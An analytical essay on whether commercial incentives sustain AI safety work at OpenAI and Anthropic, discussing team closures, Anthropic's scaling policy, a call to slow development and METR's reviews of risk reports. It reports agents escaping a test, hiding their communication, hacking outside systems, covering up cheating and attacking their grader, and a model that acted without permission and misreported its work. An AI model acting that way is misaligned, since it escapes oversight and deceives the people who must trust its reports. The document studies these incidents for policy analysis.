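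The closest comparison in AI safety is with recruitment. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may not want to join a company that describes safety mainly as a way to win customers, because she may expect it to lose interest in safety when customers do. If enough researchers reacted this way, the company would struggle to hire the people most likely to look for faults that customers never notice. The public might also trust a safety programme less after learning that its purpose was to increase sales.

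The comparison does not go much further. The women and African American students apparently reacted to the fear that an employer would see them as representatives of a group, and alignment researchers have no obvious equivalent fear. The experiments also measured feelings about invented companies rather than applications for real jobs. The participants were the people the policy was meant to help, whereas safety staff usually make commercial arguments to executives and ministers, who may well find them persuasive.

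Experimenters could test this directly for AI by giving officials or executives the same research proposal with one of three reasons for funding it: national competitiveness, public trust or the risk of catastrophe. Once the participants had decided how much to give, the experimenters could tell them that the research would no longer help anyone sell AI, and see which group cut its support the most. AI companies could test the effect on recruitment more cheaply by varying the first paragraph of their job advertisements for safety researchers and comparing who applied.

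## What companies did when safety work cost them speed

A company can easily promise a lot for safety when the promise requires no sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made public commitments that later threatened to delay a launch, use up scarce computing power or turn customers away. Their reasons for making those commitments matter as well as whether they kept them, because a company's neglect of a team it funded to prevent a catastrophe is weak evidence about safety work that companies fund because it improves their products.

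### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction and that nobody knew how to steer them. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

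OpenAI's pledge to its safety team was smaller than it sounds, because it was 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If the company had secured 100 units by then, the team would receive 20 units, or 5 a year. If the whole company was using 200 units a year by 2026, the team's share that year would be 2.5%.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic.

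OpenAI had not defended the team by its value to products, so the team's fate doesn't prove that safety research can't survive inside a commercial company, though people often cite it as proof. The announcement separated the team's work from existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer, and no customer in 2023 needed a way to control superhuman systems. Some of the research might have become useful later. In December 2023 the team reported that GPT-4, trained on the often mistaken answers of a model about as weak as GPT-2, could do language tasks nearly as well as GPT-3.5. This training method could help a company train models on questions its staff can't answer, but no product depended on it then.

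The team was therefore close to project C in the earlier funding example, which would have removed a lot of risk but had no private value. Supporters of the instrumental justification can contrast the team with Leike's work on InstructGPT, which OpenAI kept funding because customers liked the result. Critics can reply that the pledge itself was useful to OpenAI. It brought good publicity and probably attracted researchers in 2023, before OpenAI had to hand over most of the promised computing power.

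Besides commercial pressure, the team had to contend with a conflict between Sutskever, its most senior supporter, and Sam Altman, who controlled its budget. In November 2023 Sutskever had joined the board members who dismissed Altman as chief executive, but Altman returned within days.

OpenAI later closed two more groups with a long-term focus. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI, ended in October 2024. Mission Alignment, which explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI kept the people who train models to behave well and test them before release, and it expanded its work on monitoring. This roughly fits the instrumental explanation, since the surviving groups did work that OpenAI needed for its launches. But three closures are a small sample, and some researchers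 moved to other teams, where they may have continued the same work.

Some staff were dissatisfied even though safety work was useful for launches. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about extinction and objected to how OpenAI handled ordinary risks. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week.

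### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic, Leike's new employer, claims to have avoided the conflict by making safety an advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the race to the top spreads good practices. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published techniques, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic also attracts talented people, which puts pressure on its competitors.

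Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of these to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in that practice. Amodei mentions customers only briefly, saying they "sometimes" have a similar effect.

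This is one chief executive's account of conversations that mostly took place elsewhere. Mowshowitz also points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which could give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. A rival has clearly followed Anthropic at least once. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on the same day. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident and had its own reasons to reassure people.

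Anthropic's safety work helps it hire because many researchers want to prevent harm, whether or not doing so makes money. The commercial advantage would disappear if they stopped caring, so the instrumental justification depends on people who value safety for other reasons. Staff who care about safety can also leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, and his resignation helped bring safety concerns to a wide public.

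Amodei admits that staying ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

### What Anthropic gave up

In autumn 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of decisions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated concern. The list included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of safety decisions that had lost the company money or political support, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The table lists some of these safety decisions alongside benefits that a sceptic could point to.

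| Decision | What Anthropic says it cost | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | Avoiding blame for a wave of cyberattacks |
| Strict filters on questions about biology | Custom from biologists, whom rivals court with looser filters | Avoiding blame for a biological attack |
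| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Significant short-term business | Goodwill in Washington, fewer chances for rivals to copy its models |
| Supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law | Political attacks when regulation was unpopular | Rules that it already met |

The delay to Mythos is probably the strongest case. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic at first gave it only to organisations that could use it to repair software. Ordinary customers would have gained a better model from an immediate release. Anthropic bore the cost of a delay that mostly protected people who had never dealt with it, so the direct justification explains the delay better than customer demand does. Amodei concedes that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on the list,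 and Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

The biology filters are a more mixed case. They refuse enough legitimate questions that biologists joke about them. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. A safety measure can make a product less useful and still provide less protection than the company thought.

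Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained one of the company's best-known promises, to hold back more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Version 3, from early 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document is a plan Anthropic can change at any time. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

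Version 3 did add regular public reports on risk, and it lets senior executives and the board veto large advances in capability beforehand. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. So Anthropic kept the obligations to explain itself and dropped the one most likely to make it lose its lead. In the racing model, a company's promise slows its rivals only if the company is bound by it, and Anthropic can now rewrite this one.

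### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached systems outside the company. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who want AI development stopped, trace the trouble to May, when agents inside the company began to get out onto the internet. By July the agents were breaking into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July. In August an investigation by the evaluation group METR revealed that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

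The agents were meant to solve a cybersecurity exercise. They communicated secretly on message boards, disobeyed instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. They also tried to break into the program that graded them.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The agents gained control of the computers running their evaluation, but did not come to treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own will, and they are powerful tools that can cause terrible damage without any such motive. Other sceptics blame bad programming and poor security.

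The two interpretations call for different remedies, but in both the failure began where customers couldn't see it. A company that improves safety to please customers will test how its agents treat customers' files and money, but has less reason to examine how they behave in its own laboratory. OpenAI did have internal safeguards, so this weaker incentive can't fully explain the failure.

Anthropic had a similar but less severe incident, in which agents manipulated people. It told Congress that such incidents were best explained by misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, but later withdrew from that position. A company that sells agents would naturally prefer to blame misconfiguration, because a customer can fix it.

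OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before offering it to a limited group of users. Then, on September 20, another research model found a gap in its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI also halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions. After the accident, better containment would help OpenAI resume building models, so containment work had an instrumental justification that had been much weaker in the spring.

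### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done.

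Part of the problem came from OpenAI's success in reducing "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Suppose a customer asks an agent to update 50 computers, and the agent has no password for one of them. A lazy agent might stop after 30, while an overeager one might search the network for the missing password. The customer probably wants the agent to update 49 and ask about the last, but training that rewards persistence can just as easily teach it to search for the password. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

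OpenAI withheld the model even though it had planned a launch and presumably expected to profit from it. This is better evidence than a pledge, but it doesn't show which justification prevailed. Someone who cared only about OpenAI's profits could have made the same decision, because customers who can't trust an agent's account of its own work may cancel their subscriptions, and another public accident so soon after the first would have been very damaging.

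The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It reported that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so OpenAI's standard evidently allows a model to get worse in some respects even in an area that contributed to GPT-6.1 being dropped. The company said that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had accepted at least some alignment tax in the form of time, but we can infer little from a few weeks about how it would treat a delay of a year.

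### The call to slow down

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi reads an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as defending the AI race on the ground that others would go ahead regardless. By September Amodei had changed course and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asked the industry to slow capability growth so that safety work could catch up.

The essay's main reasons for slowing down are about safety itself. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause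 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce such risks, which would be a reason to slow down even if the research never improved a product.

Amodei then explained why the advice was new, using a version of the reverse claim, that safety research needs capable models. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much from models that could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He called current models a "gold mine". This argument supports slowing down now, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to help build the current models so quickly.

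The essay's instrumental arguments are about what developers would lose by slowing down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead in AI, and would encourage a race to the top. He reasons that nobody loses their place if everyone slows down together. He does not claim here that safety makes models more capable, so his argument is much closer to the racing model's case for binding rules than to the hope for a negative alignment tax.

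Under the plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators this access. It did not promise to slow down alone, which would have required a greater sacrifice.

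In a second essay in November, Amodei added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development. The essay also described voluntary first steps by Anthropic towards the same framework. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, but promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is a direct commitment, but its effect depends largely on who would decide that the condition had been met.

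Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a more urgent case in lectures that month, speaking in a personal capacity. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at roughly one in two if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and argued that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security and institutions to slow down further later. One of Christiano's worries is that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

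### Allies, governments and a lawsuit

Amodei's competitors quickly agreed. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters, though Nadella added that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Agreeing required little of them at this stage, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

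President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. For years companies and ministers had defended safety research as a way to keep a country ahead. Trump's reply follows from the same premise, that a country should stay ahead, once safety requires it to slow down. Arguing that alignment research helps a country win the race gives its government no reason to accept alignment work that might put it behind.

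The refusal was partial. A later White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The White House could accept such measures without giving up any speed.

Coordination was also legally risky. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought they could begin without one. On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. The commercial argument for safety assumes that customers will reward caution, but these paying customers sued over a slowdown, although a few plaintiffs can't represent a billion users. The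 threat of such suits also encourages companies to act separately, and a company that slows down alone falls further behind than one that slows down with its competitors.

### Self-interest or too little restraint

Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern is probably sincere but observes that every proposal would benefit Anthropic. The company was leading the race and preparing to go public, so limits on the pace of progress would help it keep its lead. It already used the testing and auditing practices that it wanted governments to require of others. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and the fate of the scaling policy partly supports that prediction. Another common suspicion is that AI companies want to slow their own enormous capital spending.

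Supporters of the instrumental justification would not find Karpf's observation damaging in itself, because they want safety measures that benefit the companies adopting them and therefore last. But the measures may not last if Anthropic's interests change, since a company that gains from a speed limit while it leads may want the limit lifted once it falls behind.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would remain independent. Bank supervisors work among a bank's employees because the law requires it, backed by the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic who earns a fifth of what the employees alongside them earn will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed.

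Mowshowitz approves of much of what Amodei proposes but thinks the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards is still woefully inadequate. He argues that Anthropic leads other companies both to copy its practices and to chase superintelligence, which is a bad trade if those practices would not make superintelligence safe. Since Amodei concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company in second place, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead.

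Both critics could point to Anthropic's own pace. From mid-August to late October, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, and credited much of the acceleration to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Amodei published the first essay during the assessment. METR's comparison shows how fast a company devoted to safety had been progressing before the essay, but only a few weeks of the year it covers came afterward, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down in response.

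### Whether Anthropic could show that the risk was low

By late 2026, Anthropic was about as good an example as supporters of the instrumental justification could want. It had a reputation for safety, some of the best models in the world, and plans for what might be the largest share sale ever. If safety work that succeeds commercially is also enough to control the danger, Anthropic should have been able to show it.

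Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" six months earlier. The report supports this rating with several claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment the company has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

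METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

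A simple calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters. Let the risk be

$$R = m \times c \times f$$

where $m$ is the chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, $c$ is the chance that it would be capable of one if it tried, and $f$ is the chance that the safeguards would then fail. Suppose that $m$ is 10%, $c$ is 1% and $f$ is 50%. The risk is 0.05%, which sounds reassuring, although the alignment training and safeguards are poor. If a later model raises $c$ to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high. To keep it at 0.05%, the company would have to make its alignment and safeguards fifty times better in the meantime.

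The numbers are invented, but if METR is right, Anthropic is in a similar position, because every improvement that makes Claude more valuable to customers also weakens the main reason for thinking it safe. Anthropic may still have aligned its models well but been unable to prove it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's admission that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe, which would make alignment harder to prove. Commercial success can't prove it either, because customers see only how a model behaves in ordinary use.

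The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not do so or remove anything, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR had much more access for a separate review of the risk that AI would speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The question soon came up again with Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed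 the threshold. Mowshowitz found this impossible to justify with any confidence, although METR's estimate was for a slightly different internal model. Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judges when a model has crossed it, so it is hard to rule out a commercial interest in the answer.

Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, gave two reasons for this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Since both reasons favour secrecy,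 nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the safety reason would have been enough without the commercial one.

The embedded evaluators have faced the same obstacle. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff employee-like access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends on company policy. Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered everything it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.
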